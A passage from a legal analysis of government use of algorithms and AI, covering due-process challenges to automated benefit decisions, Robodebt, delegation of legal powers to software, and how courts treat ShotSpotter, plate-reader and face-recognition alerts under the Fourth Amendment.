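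An adequate letter would be harder to write for a system that learns patterns from past cases. Florida's program compared an income with a limit, and the state could print both. Suppose a welfare agency stops a payment because a model gives the recipient a 93% chance of having committed fraud. She can't check that figure if the letter reports nothing else. She needs to know, for example, that the model relied on a wage record from a particular employer, so that she can reply that she has never worked there. A language model could write her a fluent explanation for a fraction of a cent, but the explanation would be useless or even harmful if it did not match the agency's actual grounds.

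### Bad formulas and secret scores

A clear letter doesn't help much if the formula behind the decision is unsound. Idaho used a budget tool to decide how much Medicaid money adults with developmental disabilities could spend on their care. When many budgets fell, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The recipients obtained it in *K.W. v. Armstrong* and had experts examine it. The state had built the tool from a small set of past cases after discarding most of its records as incomplete or implausible.

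In 2016 a federal judge in Idaho ruled that the tool was so unreliable that using it to set budgets violated due process. The ruling goes further than *Chianne D.* because the Idaho judge objected to the calculation itself, whereas Judge Howard took Florida's eligibility rules as given and objected to how the state explained its decisions. The availability of appeals did not change the Idaho result, partly because many of the people affected would struggle to appeal without help. The ruling is the best American authority for requiring a government to check whether its software works before relying on it, but it is one trial judge's decision, which other courts need not follow.

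*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) was about jobs, which can also be property if a contract or statute protects them. The school district bought software that scored teachers by comparing their pupils' test results with the results it predicted, and used low scores as a reason to dismiss them. The supplier kept its source code secret, and the general information teachers received about the method was not enough to recalculate their own scores. The district admitted that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

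The judge decided only that the teachers had enough evidence to take their procedural due process claim to trial, so he refused to grant the school district summary judgment (a ruling in its favour without a trial) on that claim. He rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. He did not find that secret algorithms violate due process, although writers often cite the case as such a finding. The parties later settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores that they could not verify.

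The judge's reasoning is still useful, even though it settled nothing. He accepted that the supplier might be entitled to keep its code private as a trade secret. If so, the remedy would be for the district to stop using the scores to dismiss people. This seems right, because a government chooses its suppliers and can insist on disclosure before it signs, whereas the teacher or benefit recipient had no say in the contract.

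### Reviewers who are paid from savings

*Goldberg* also requires an impartial decision-maker, and the way a government pays its contractors can put that impartiality in doubt. In January 2026, the federal agency that runs Medicare started a planned six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI and other software to review requests for certain treatments that the agency thinks doctors overuse, such as knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. Only a doctor or other qualified clinician may refuse a request. The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves by not paying for inappropriate care, adjusted for the quality of their work.

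The Supreme Court has long distrusted this sort of incentive in judges. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), it held that a village mayor violated due process by trying people for alcohol offences when he received a fee only if he convicted them. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Court allowed private insurers to appoint the officers who heard disputes over Medicare claims, but it relied on the fact that the insurers were spending federal money and had no financial stake in the outcome. A WISeR company does have a financial stake, which seems to distinguish WISeR from the arrangement the Court allowed.

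The government can reasonably reply that the Court is more tolerant of financial incentives for people who enforce rules than for people who judge cases, and that a contractor's reviewer might count as an enforcer. It can also point out that patients and doctors can resubmit a request or appeal to officials who do not share in the savings. But the appeal may not be a complete answer, because in *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972) the Court held that a defendant was entitled to a neutral judge from the start, and that the chance of a fresh trial later did not make up for the lack of one.

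A patient might also lose before a court considered bias. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), injured workers complained that insurers could withhold payment for treatment while a reviewer decided whether it was reasonable and necessary. The Supreme Court held that the workers had no property interest in the payment until someone had established that the treatment met that standard. Medicare defines its coverage in almost the same words. A court could distinguish the two programmes, but *Sullivan* is probably a bigger obstacle for the patient than any of the case law on bias.

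Using software for part of the work does little to reduce the risk of bias, because the company still decides how readily the software flags a request and how many requests each clinician must review in a day. If the savings-based payment formula affects those choices, the patient could face a biased process even though the model applies the same criteria to every file.

### Hearings or audits?

Some scholars think lawyers focus too much on individual hearings. If all 500,000 people in the Florida class had asked for a one-hour hearing, the state would have needed about 250 officials working full-time for a year to hold them. Most people who lose a benefit never appeal, often because they don't understand the decision or assume it must be right. When someone wins an appeal, the agency corrects that one case and may leave the underlying fault in place.

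Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that quality control could protect claimants better than more hearings would. Ames, Handan-Nader, Ho and Marcus made a similar argument in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), a study of the board that hears American veterans' benefit appeals. They wanted agencies with huge caseloads to evaluate the whole system, because a hearing before an overworked judge may offer little protection. An agency could draw a random sample of decisions, have experts decide them again and use the results to find the causes of error.

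Auditors do not need a large sample to estimate the error rate. If they rechecked 400 randomly chosen terminations and found 32 mistakes, they could estimate the rate at 8%, give or take about 2.7 percentage points. The Florida court would have learned far more about the risk of error from that estimate than it could from four witnesses. But Lynn Hearn of the Florida Health Justice Project told the Florida Trib that the plaintiffs' lawyers saw no sign during the litigation that Florida regularly conducted such audits.

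*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposed "prospective benchmarking" for AI, in which an agency would set aside a random group of cases for people to decide without the software, then compare the results. The comparison would also show whether caseworkers had begun to defer to the system. It would not show which decision was right when the results differed, so the agency would need someone to investigate the differences.

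The veterans' board also shows how evaluation can go wrong. Its existing programme for checking decision quality reported accuracy rates above 90%, but the court that reviews the board was sending back most of the decisions that veterans appealed. Part of the gap comes from which veterans choose to appeal, but Ames and his colleagues concluded that the programme had also used too lenient a standard. An agency that grades its own work has a reason to be generous, so an audit is much more useful if outsiders set the standard or can see the data.

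Courts have not accepted audits as a substitute for notice and a hearing, and they have good practical reason not to, because an audit may miss errors that the recipient could identify. Amy LeBlanc's 11-year-old daughter, who has cerebral palsy, lost her Medicaid in 2024. The first letter did not mention income. The corrected letter, required by Judge Howard's order, said the state had counted $3,727.75 a month. LeBlanc told the Florida Trib that this figure left out deductions her family was entitled to because her husband drives for Amazon and DoorDash. She hadn't known she was supposed to report them. An auditor who checked the state's figure against the state's records could easily have marked the case as correct.

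## May an official hand a legal power to a machine?

Public officials have only the powers that the law gives them, and a statute usually gives a power to a particular person, such as the Secretary of a department. If the Secretary had no right to pass that power to software, a court can set aside the software's decision, even if it was correct and clearly explained, and the recipient had a fair chance to object. The same flaw would affect every other case the system handled.

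In the United States, a challenger can argue that the statute does not let the official act through a machine, that the agency adopted the system's formula without consulting the public, or that the Constitution forbids the arrangement. The statutory argument is usually the most promising, and the constitutional one is almost untested.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

Australian statutes often expressly authorise automated decisions. Since 2001, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 has allowed the Secretary to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which then count as the Secretary's own. In *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 statutes with provisions that authorise automation. Some of these provisions only authorise automation, while others add safeguards.

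The Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts the government's legislation. Its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) requires express authority whenever a system itself makes a decision under legislation, and requires the statute to name, by position, a person who is ultimately responsible. It advises extra care over decisions that need judgement, such as whether someone made reasonable efforts. Software might apply fixed criteria to cases that an official should consider individually, which lawyers call fettering a discretion.

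Britain has a similar provision for benefits. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make the Secretary of State's decisions if one of the Secretary of State's officers is responsible for operating it.

These provisions identify who must answer for a decision, but they don't ensure that a person considered it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that legitimate authority must trace back to a human decision-maker, and that the better a system performs, the harder it is to second-guess. This is a reasonable worry about legitimacy, but it would not help a claimant much in court, because if the legislature has treated the computer's decision as the Secretary's, a judge has little reason to look for a human who made it.

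Under section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (a choice between lawful outcomes) nor a margin of judgement (latitude in applying a vague legal concept). If a welfare agency worked under this rule and a legal provision permitted automation, a computer could check whether a claimant's income exceeded a limit, but it could not decide whether to waive a repayment because of hardship if the law left that choice to the agency.

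The German rule has two weaknesses. It covers only full automation, so it may not apply to a decision that an employee has given token approval. It is also an ordinary statute, so the legislature can make exceptions.

Australia has recently gone in the opposite direction. A 2026 bill on its National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support, allowed computers to make "evaluative determinations". These include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The bill received Royal Assent on 20 August, according to Weisenberger's *Robodebt encore?* (2026), and its automation provisions were due to start a week later. The government argued in the explanatory memorandum to the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Parliament of Australia,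 2026) that the scheme's agency could not serve its hundreds of thousands of users without computer programs. It also promised safeguards, but Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, thought they were too weak and that automated decisions would be harder to review.

In Australia's aged care system, human assessors collect the information, but a tool sets each person's level of funding. The assessors could not override it, iTnews reported in July. The tool placed some people in a lower funding category even though their health had deteriorated. The health department received 834 requests for internal review of the tool's decisions after the tool became mandatory in November 2025. The Senate has passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgement, but the lower house had not passed it by the time of the report.

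American statutes rarely address whether an official may delegate a decision to a machine. They typically provide that "the Secretary shall determine" something, and courts have to work out who else may do it. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a federal appeals court held that an official is presumed to be allowed to delegate a power to subordinates, but not to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it. Software is neither, and an agency would argue that it is a tool, like a calculator, and that the official made the decision by choosing to use it.

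That argument is convincing when the software applies criteria that officials wrote. If a program compares income with a limit, somebody with authority chose the limit. The argument is weaker for a model that learned from past cases to predict fraud, because there may be no official who chose, or even knows, the factors that caused it to stop a particular payment. Some statutes also make the argument harder to sustain by specifying who must do the work. The federal food stamp law, for example, requires the state personnel who certify households to be employed under merit-system standards, and Congress evidently had human employees in mind.

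### When a formula needs public notice

An agency that is allowed to use software may still have to consult the public about it first. American agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, a process called notice and comment. This requirement may cover a formula that determines everyone's benefits, because such a formula looks a lot like a rule.

*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) is the leading example. The state's Medicaid programme paid for carers to help disabled people at home, and nurses used their own judgement to set the number of hours. In 2016 the agency began using an algorithm instead. A nurse still asked each person questions, but the algorithm sorted people into categories by their answers, and the category determined the hours. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) describes how the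 system reduced an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems".

Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients argued that the agency had never properly told the public about the change. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm because the recipients were likely to win on this point. They did not have to prove that the formula was irrational, which would have been much harder. But the ruling applied Arkansas law and left the agency free to adopt the same algorithm after proper notice.

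The equivalent federal claim can be harder to bring. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, exempts from notice and comment both matters relating to public benefits and "interpretive" rules, which explain existing law without changing it. Other statutes, including one for Medicare, fill some of these gaps, but a federal benefits agency might be able to change its software without consulting the public.

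A further difficulty arises when an agency consults the public about a model and later retrains it. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes that after a "material model change" the agency should have to update its documentation of the system, give notice and explain the expected impact. To decide whether a change is material, he would consider whether it substantially alters approval rates, the factors that drive the outputs, the effects on different groups or the system's basic architecture. Minor updates would be exempt, because agencies could otherwise hardly maintain their software.

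Approval rates alone would be a poor test of an update. Suppose the old and new versions of a model both refuse 30,000 of 100,000 applicants, but the new version refuses 3,000 people whom the old one would have approved and approves 3,000 whom the old one would have refused. The change matters a great deal to those 6,000 people, and an agency could find them by running both versions on the same old cases before installing the update.

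Caputo's proposal must also comply with *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that judges may not demand more procedure for changes to interpretive rules than the Act requires. Caputo replies that an update that materially alters the standard amends the rule, so the Act's existing process for amendments should apply. This reply only partly succeeds. If the update amends a rule that needed notice and comment, the agency must go through the full process again, not the lighter version Caputo prefers. Courts probably can't create the lighter version themselves, so Congress or the agencies would have to adopt it.

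### Does the Constitution require a human official?

Under the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution, the president appoints the most senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president, the courts or department heads appoint the rest. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission were officers because they held continuing positions and exercised "significant authority". They ran hearings, ruled on evidence and issued decisions that became final if the Commission chose not to review them. Commission staff had selected the judge in Lucia's case, so Lucia was entitled to a new hearing before someone else.

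A federal system that ends disability payments could have just as much authority, particularly if its decisions stand unless somebody intervenes, yet nobody has appointed it under the Appointments Clause. Allowing such a system would let an agency avoid the Clause by replacing an official with software, which seems to defeat the Clause's purpose of making the people who exercise federal power accountable.

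The simplest reply is that the Appointments Clause applies to people. *The Test for Determining "Officer" Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025), guidance to other agencies from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, refers to "individuals" who occupy a continuing position in the federal government, and software does not fit that description.

A better reply is that the official keeps the power. Gelblum, in *Distinguishing Administrative Delegations from Constitutional Offices*, argues that the Clause does not apply to someone acting as the agent of a properly appointed officer. He was writing about civil servants, but the reasoning could extend to software. *Offices and Administrative Delegations* (2024) takes a similar view but adds that such a delegation lapses when the officer's post is vacant, because the agent no longer has anyone to act for. On that theory, a system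 could lose its authority when an official resigns.

This reply depends on the officer having real control. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court objected that no superior officer could reverse the rulings of certain patent judges, and solved the problem by giving the head of the patent office the power to review them. An agency would therefore be much safer if a properly appointed officer could reverse anything its system did. The Clause covers only federal officers, so it does not apply to a state welfare agency.

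A second constitutional argument concerns the company behind the system. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not give unsupervised governmental power to a private body. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their smaller competitors. Four years later, the Court allowed coal producers to propose prices to a federal commission that could approve, reject or modify them.

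Suppose an agency uses a model to stop federal payments, and a supplier hosts the model, updates it and keeps its workings secret. A recipient could argue that the supplier is exercising government power that nobody in government can supervise. The agency would answer that it chose the system and can switch it off. It has a strong case if it also sets the thresholds and approves the results.

The approval may not need to be careful. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to calculate figures for a federal agency. It was enough that the company's recommendations needed the agency's consent, "regardless of how freely given". Even approvals as quick as those of Cigna's doctors might satisfy this test.

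The law is less clear if the system acts before anyone approves. Two appeals courts have disagreed over a private authority that enforces horseracing rules under Federal Trade Commission supervision. The Fifth Circuit found the arrangement unconstitutional, partly because penalties take effect immediately and the Commission reviews them only afterwards. The Sixth Circuit upheld it, reasoning that the Commission can review sanctions and could make rules to increase its control. As of September 2026, parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to step in. Stopping a payment at once and hearing an appeal later resembles the arrangement that troubled the Fifth Circuit.

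Some scholars doubt that the doctrine exists. Volokh (2023), in *The Myth of the Federal Private Nondelegation Doctrine*, calls it "elusive, if not nonexistent". But he wrote before *Consumers' Research*, in which the Court applied the doctrine's test without questioning it.

No American court appears to have decided whether either constitutional argument limits what an AI system may do. Judges usually avoid constitutional questions if they can resolve a case on other grounds, so they seem more likely to rule first that a particular statute requires a human decision.

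### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic and no AI, was unlawful even though its software worked as its designers intended. Starting with a pilot in 2015, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and a recipient did not provide payslips or other evidence, the software averaged their annual income across the year and used the average to calculate the benefit they should have received each fortnight.

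A person's entitlement depended on what they had actually earned in each fortnight. A woman might earn A$26,000 during six months of work, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other six months. Averaging her income over the year would give A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The software would then calculate that the government had overpaid her, even though she had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

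*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) points out that the letters pressed people to prove they did not owe a debt, when the government should have had to prove that they did. Many of the alleged debts were years old, and people no longer had their payslips. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, but now they did so on a huge scale. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* notes that the government gradually removed human review of the debt notices.

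Section 6A allowed the Secretary to make decisions by computer, but it did not make the scheme lawful, because neither a computer nor a human had the power to demand money based on an average that did not show what the person had earned. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the proposal might not comply with the law. In November 2019, shortly after a class action began, the government conceded in a separate case brought by Deanna Amato that it had no proper basis for her debt.

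According to *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the government settled the class action for about A$1.2 billion and agreed to refund or cancel 470,000 debts. Most of that sum was money the government had taken unlawfully or would no longer demand, and only A$112 million was compensation. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Its evidence about what officials had known led the claimants to seek more compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

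The Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. It also wanted agencies to explain their systems in plain language and make their algorithms available to independent experts. In January 2026, Australia's information commissioner published a review of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions, and iTnews reported that only four disclosed on their websites that they did so. Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced in September, would create a mandatory framework, but the government was still consulting on its own framework.

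Weisenberger asks whether the new disability law could lead to another Robodebt. The law expressly authorises the disability agency to automate, but Robodebt also had some express authority. The new power would not make the agency's decisions lawful if its software used a formula that conflicted with the scheme's own rules.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

The executive branch, rather than Congress, wrote the US government's rules for its own use of AI. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued Memorandum M-25-21. It directs agencies to adopt AI faster and imposes extra requirements on "high-impact" uses, broadly those in which an AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights or safety. Ending someone's federal benefits would normally qualify.

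For these uses, an agency must test the system before deployment, assess its likely impact and monitor it afterwards. It must also train the staff who operate it, provide appropriate human oversight and give people a way to appeal. An agency that can't meet these requirements has to stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, of which 445, about one in eight, were high-impact, according to Caputo. These counts are a poor measure of how many people the systems affect, because one entry might cover a handful of decisions and another a million. Agencies also classify their own systems, and have some reason to avoid the high-impact label, which brings more work.

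An individual probably can't sue an agency just for breaking these rules. The memorandum is an instruction from one part of the executive branch to another, and the White House can rewrite it, as it did when it replaced the previous administration's version. Caputo wants documentation of AI systems to be part of the official record courts examine when they review an agency's decision, and wants this requirement based in statute so that people could enforce it.

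A recipient might still use a breach indirectly. If the agency skipped the required testing, she could cite this as evidence that its procedure carried a high risk of error, or argue that the agency acted arbitrarily by ignoring its own standards. But the memorandum cannot give an agency a power that Congress withheld. It also does not bind the states, so it would not help someone whose state welfare agency had used AI to stop her payment.

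## When may the police act on an AI alert?

A false fraud alert may not entitle a benefit recipient to a hearing, but it can still lead an investigator to visit her. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, limits what the investigator may do next. It has no special rule for software. Courts consider what the police knew about a person when they acted, including any alert.

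### How much suspicion the police need

The police need no suspicion to read an alert, drive to an address or ask someone questions that she is free to ignore. To stop her briefly, they need reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts suggesting that she is involved in a crime. To arrest her or search her home, they need probable cause, which for a search means a "fair probability" of finding evidence. A home search normally also requires a warrant, which a judge issues after reading an officer's sworn statement. A fraud investigator may therefore respond to an alert by checking the welfare agency's own records, but can't search the recipient's flat because of the alert unless a judge agrees that there is probable cause.

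Neither reasonable suspicion nor probable cause is defined as a percentage. In *Commonwealth v. Foster* (Dougherty, 2026), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court quoted an earlier ruling that reasonable suspicion "falls considerably short" of 51% accuracy. An AI alert can therefore justify a stop even if the system is wrong quite often. Probable cause is more demanding, but it doesn't require 51% either.

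### Drug dogs and controlled tests

The Supreme Court's most useful ruling on the reliability of alerts is *Florida v. Harris* (2013, reproduced on FindLaw), which concerned a police dog called Aldo. Aldo alerted at the door of Clayton Harris's truck, and the officer searched it. He found none of the drugs that Aldo was trained to detect, but he did find 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. Aldo alerted to the same truck again while Harris was on bail, and the officer found nothing of interest.

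Florida's highest court ruled against the police because the officer had not kept full records of how often he found no drugs after Aldo alerted. The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Kagan wrote that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after controlled tests, a court can presume that its alert provides probable cause. The defendant may rebut this, for example by showing that the tests were too lax or that the officer prompted the dog. She preferred tests to field records because testers know where the drugs are. An officer who finds nothing can't tell whether the dog made a mistake or smelled drugs that someone had already removed.

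A police force could defend software in the same way, with test results that the defendant could challenge. But Kagan's reason for discounting field records applies less to face recognition, which has no equivalent of a lingering smell. If the matched man was hundreds of miles from the crime, the match was wrong, and the police can record the error. Courts should therefore give field records more weight for face recognition than *Harris* gave them for dogs.

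### Gunshot alerts and number plates

ShotSpotter uses microphones to detect possible gunfire and estimate where it came from. Human reviewers listen to the recording before the company alerts the police. At about 2 a.m. one night in 2019, a Pittsburgh officer received two alerts reporting five shots near the same address. He arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second and saw Jamar Foster and a woman in a parked car, with nobody else around. Foster got out and walked towards a house, while the woman moved about and seemed to grab things. The officer ordered Foster back.

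The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in May 2026 that the stop was lawful. The majority relied on the alerts, the officer's quick arrival, the absence of other people and the pair's apparently evasive behaviour, and accepted that any one of these alone might not have been enough. Dissenting in *Commonwealth v. Foster*, Donohue (2026) replied that an alert does not identify who fired the shot. ShotSpotter takes 30 to 45 seconds to send an alert, so the shooter could have left, and the officer had said that its locations were accurate only to within 80 to 100 feet.

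The majority's result is defensible because reasonable suspicion is a low standard, but its claim that the pair were at the "precise location" goes further than the officer's evidence. Foster was convicted of drink-driving and driving on a suspended licence. He was not the shooter, but the alerts had apparently detected real gunfire, since the criminal complaint says the woman told police that she had fired her gun by accident.

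The Wisconsin Supreme Court had reached a similar result in *State v. Nimmer* (2022). Officers arrived within a minute of an alert and found Avan Nimmer walking alone. He sped up and reached into his left pocket while turning that side away from them, according to Urban Milwaukee's *State Supreme Court Rules in Milwaukee ShotSpotter Case*. Neither ruling allows the police to stop someone merely for being near an alert.

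Number plates are easier to check. In 2009, a San Francisco police camera misread one digit on Denise Green's plate and matched her burgundy Lexus to a stolen grey truck. Officers stopped her at gunpoint. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sent her case to a jury. Nobody disputed that an unconfirmed reading was too little to justify a stop, and an officer could have checked this one by looking at the plate. A correct reading can help justify a stop. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), the Supreme Court let an officer stop a truck whose registered owner had a revoked licence, because the owner was probably driving.

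### Face-recognition matches

A face match is harder for an officer to check than a plate-reader alert, which can be compared with the plate itself. According to the *Ohio v. Tolbert Brief* (2026) from the ACLU, a civil liberties group, the software turns a photograph of an unknown suspect into a numerical "faceprint", compares it with a database of known people, and lists possible matches in order of similarity. Someone can appear at the top of the list even if the suspect isn't in the database. The ACLU counts at least 14 known wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken matches. There may well be more, because police often don't tell defendants that they used the technology.

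Detroit police arrested Robert Williams after software matched blurry shop video from 2018 to his driving licence photo, and held him for 30 hours over a theft he had not committed. He sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, as White reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (2024). It also agreed to change its procedures. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) lists the main terms:

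- Police may not put someone in an identity line-up because of a face match alone. They need other reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- A match plus a line-up identification is never enough to seek an arrest warrant. The detective must document independent evidence, and two supervisors must approve.
- Officers must record the quality of the photograph and whether the database held other pictures of the same person that the software did not list. If prosecutors bring charges, they must receive these records.
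- The city must audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The rule on line-ups is the most important. Software picks out people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them in a line-up is likely to notice the same resemblance. The police may think they have two pieces of evidence when the second largely repeats the first. The settlement binds only Detroit, and the court can enforce it for only four years.

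Its terms would almost certainly have prevented the arrest of Porcha Woodruff the year before. A Detroit search for a carjacker's accomplice produced 73 candidates, from which an analyst chose Woodruff. The victim then picked out her mugshot, which was eight years old, from a line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant when officers arrested her. The investigating officer realised as soon as she saw her that they had the wrong woman, but Woodruff still spent the day in custody.

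She lost her lawsuit against that officer. In *Woodruff v. Oliver* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2025), Judge Judith Levy explained that a warrant is normally a complete defence to a claim of false arrest. To overcome that defence, Woodruff had to show that the officer deliberately or recklessly misled the magistrate about something that mattered, and nothing suggested that the officer had known about the pregnancy. Judge Levy called the ACLU's criticisms of face recognition compelling, but she did not decide whether the match had tainted the line-up because Woodruff's lawyer had told the court that he was not adopting those criticisms. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her lawyer planned to appeal.

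Robert Dillon's case deals more directly with what officers leave out of warrant applications. Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that software found a "93 percent match" between Dillon and a man suspected of trying to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, some 300 miles from Dillon's home. The score measures how similar the two images looked to the software, not the probability that Dillon was the suspect. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer's warrant application omitted the poor quality of the image and a plate-reader search indicating that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county. If that is right, the officer told the judge about the automated result that pointed to Dillon but not the one that pointed away from him.

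An Ohio detective did not mention facial recognition when he applied to search a murder suspect's flat. His application said that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an intelligence-sharing office. The identification was a Clearview AI match, which came with a warning that it was only a lead. A trial judge excluded the gun that officers found. In *State v. Tolbert* (Calabrese, 2025), an appeals court reversed that ruling because the judge had not decided whether the detective was deliberately or recklessly misleading, or whether the rest of his statement established probable cause. The appeals court did not hold that a match is enough for probable cause. The case later returned to the appeals court, where the ACLU filed its 2026 brief. The state can reasonably argue that the search was lawful without the match, because video showed the gunman running towards the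 building and a detective later saw a man with similar clothing and build going in and out.

Judges can't assess a face recognition match they don't know about. In *State v. Miles*, decided in June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court required the state to tell defendants when it has used face recognition and to provide information about how it did so. The court considered this necessary for a fair trial (Lesley, 2026, *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*). The rule helps people the state prosecutes, but disclosure comes too late to prevent a wrongful arrest.

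### Why most alerts can be wrong

British police also use face recognition on crowds, with cameras in busy places comparing everyone who passes with a watchlist. London's Metropolitan Police say this has led to 2,100 arrests since 2024. A court has upheld the practice, rejecting a challenge by claimants including Shaun Thompson, who said the cameras had wrongly identified him, according to The Record's *UK court determines police use of live facial recognition legal*. Scanning a crowd creates a statistical problem that is much smaller when police already have a suspect.

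Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 is a true match, and that a system catches 90% of true matches and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If it scans a million people, it catches 90 of the 100 true matches and wrongly flags about 9,999 of the other 999,900 people. The supplier could truthfully advertise the system as 99% accurate, even though only 90 of its 10,089 alerts, or about 0.9%, are right.

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on whom the police scan. If they use the same system only on people they already have good reason to suspect, and 1 in 5 of those people is a true match, about 96% of its alerts will be right. *Harris* is a poor guide to mass scanning partly because the officer in that case had already stopped a particular truck and noticed that the driver was shaking. Controlled tests can measure how often a system catches true matches and how often it flags the wrong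 people, but not how rare true matches are among the people it scans. Good field records would reflect all three.

An alert that is right 0.9% of the time should not amount to probable cause by itself, and it is hard to see how it could justify a stop. It can still be useful, because it raises the chance that someone is a true match from 0.01% to 0.9%. Suppose the police then look for independent evidence that fits every true match but only 1 in 100 of the false ones. Out of about 10,000 alerts, that would leave 90 true matches and about 100 false ones, so each remaining alert would have about a 47% chance of being right. A line-up would help much less, because it isn't independent of the match.

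A lower false-alert rate helps too. If the system wrongly flagged only 1 person in 100,000, it would produce about 10 false alerts alongside the 90 correct ones.

Courts rarely see figures like these. They don't insist on them, partly because the Supreme Court said in *Harris* that probable cause is not reducible to "precise definition or quantification". Defendants also often fail to raise the issue. Harris did not contest Aldo's training at trial, and the Pennsylvania court had no evidence about ShotSpotter's reliability. In *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022), the Wisconsin State Public Defender urged defence lawyers to stop conceding that the technology is accurate.

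Accuracy figures may not exist, or may measure the wrong thing. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) argued that ShotSpotter's accuracy claims count the gunshots it misses but ignore false alerts. In another brief in the case, campaigners said that fireworks caused 10% of alerts and other noises 16%, according to WITF's *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system* (2026). On those figures, up to 74% of alerts could be genuine, which is more than enough to justify sending a patrol car. The greater uncertainty is about who fired, which testing the microphones cannot resolve.

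Criminal courts also see an unrepresentative sample of searches. If police search 100 people because of alerts and find evidence on five, judges will mostly hear from those five. The other 95 are not prosecuted, so they have no criminal case in which to challenge the search.

### Evidence from a false alert

A court that finds a search unlawful may exclude the evidence, but doesn't always. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), an Alabama investigator asked whether there was a warrant for Bennie Herring's arrest. A neighbouring county's database listed one, so officers arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. The county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, but nobody had updated the database.

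The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest violated the Fourth Amendment, but voted 5–4 to let prosecutors use the evidence. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct, and that excluding it for isolated carelessness would deter too little. Courts can still exclude evidence when the police act deliberately, recklessly or with gross negligence, and in some circumstances when their negligence is recurring or systemic. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that the threat of exclusion would give police a reason to keep their databases accurate.

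Evidence found in a search prompted by an AI system's false alert may therefore be usable even if the alert did not justify the search. A defendant has a better chance of excluding it if she can show that the department kept acting on the system's alerts after learning that most were wrong. This is harder to prove if the department never records false alerts. Exclusion doesn't help someone like Woodruff, because the police found no evidence to exclude. She has to sue for damages, which has its own obstacles.

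### Files that only a machine has seen

Many alerts come from private companies, such as email and cloud storage providers that scan customers' files for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law does not require providers to scan, but it does require them to report what they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police.

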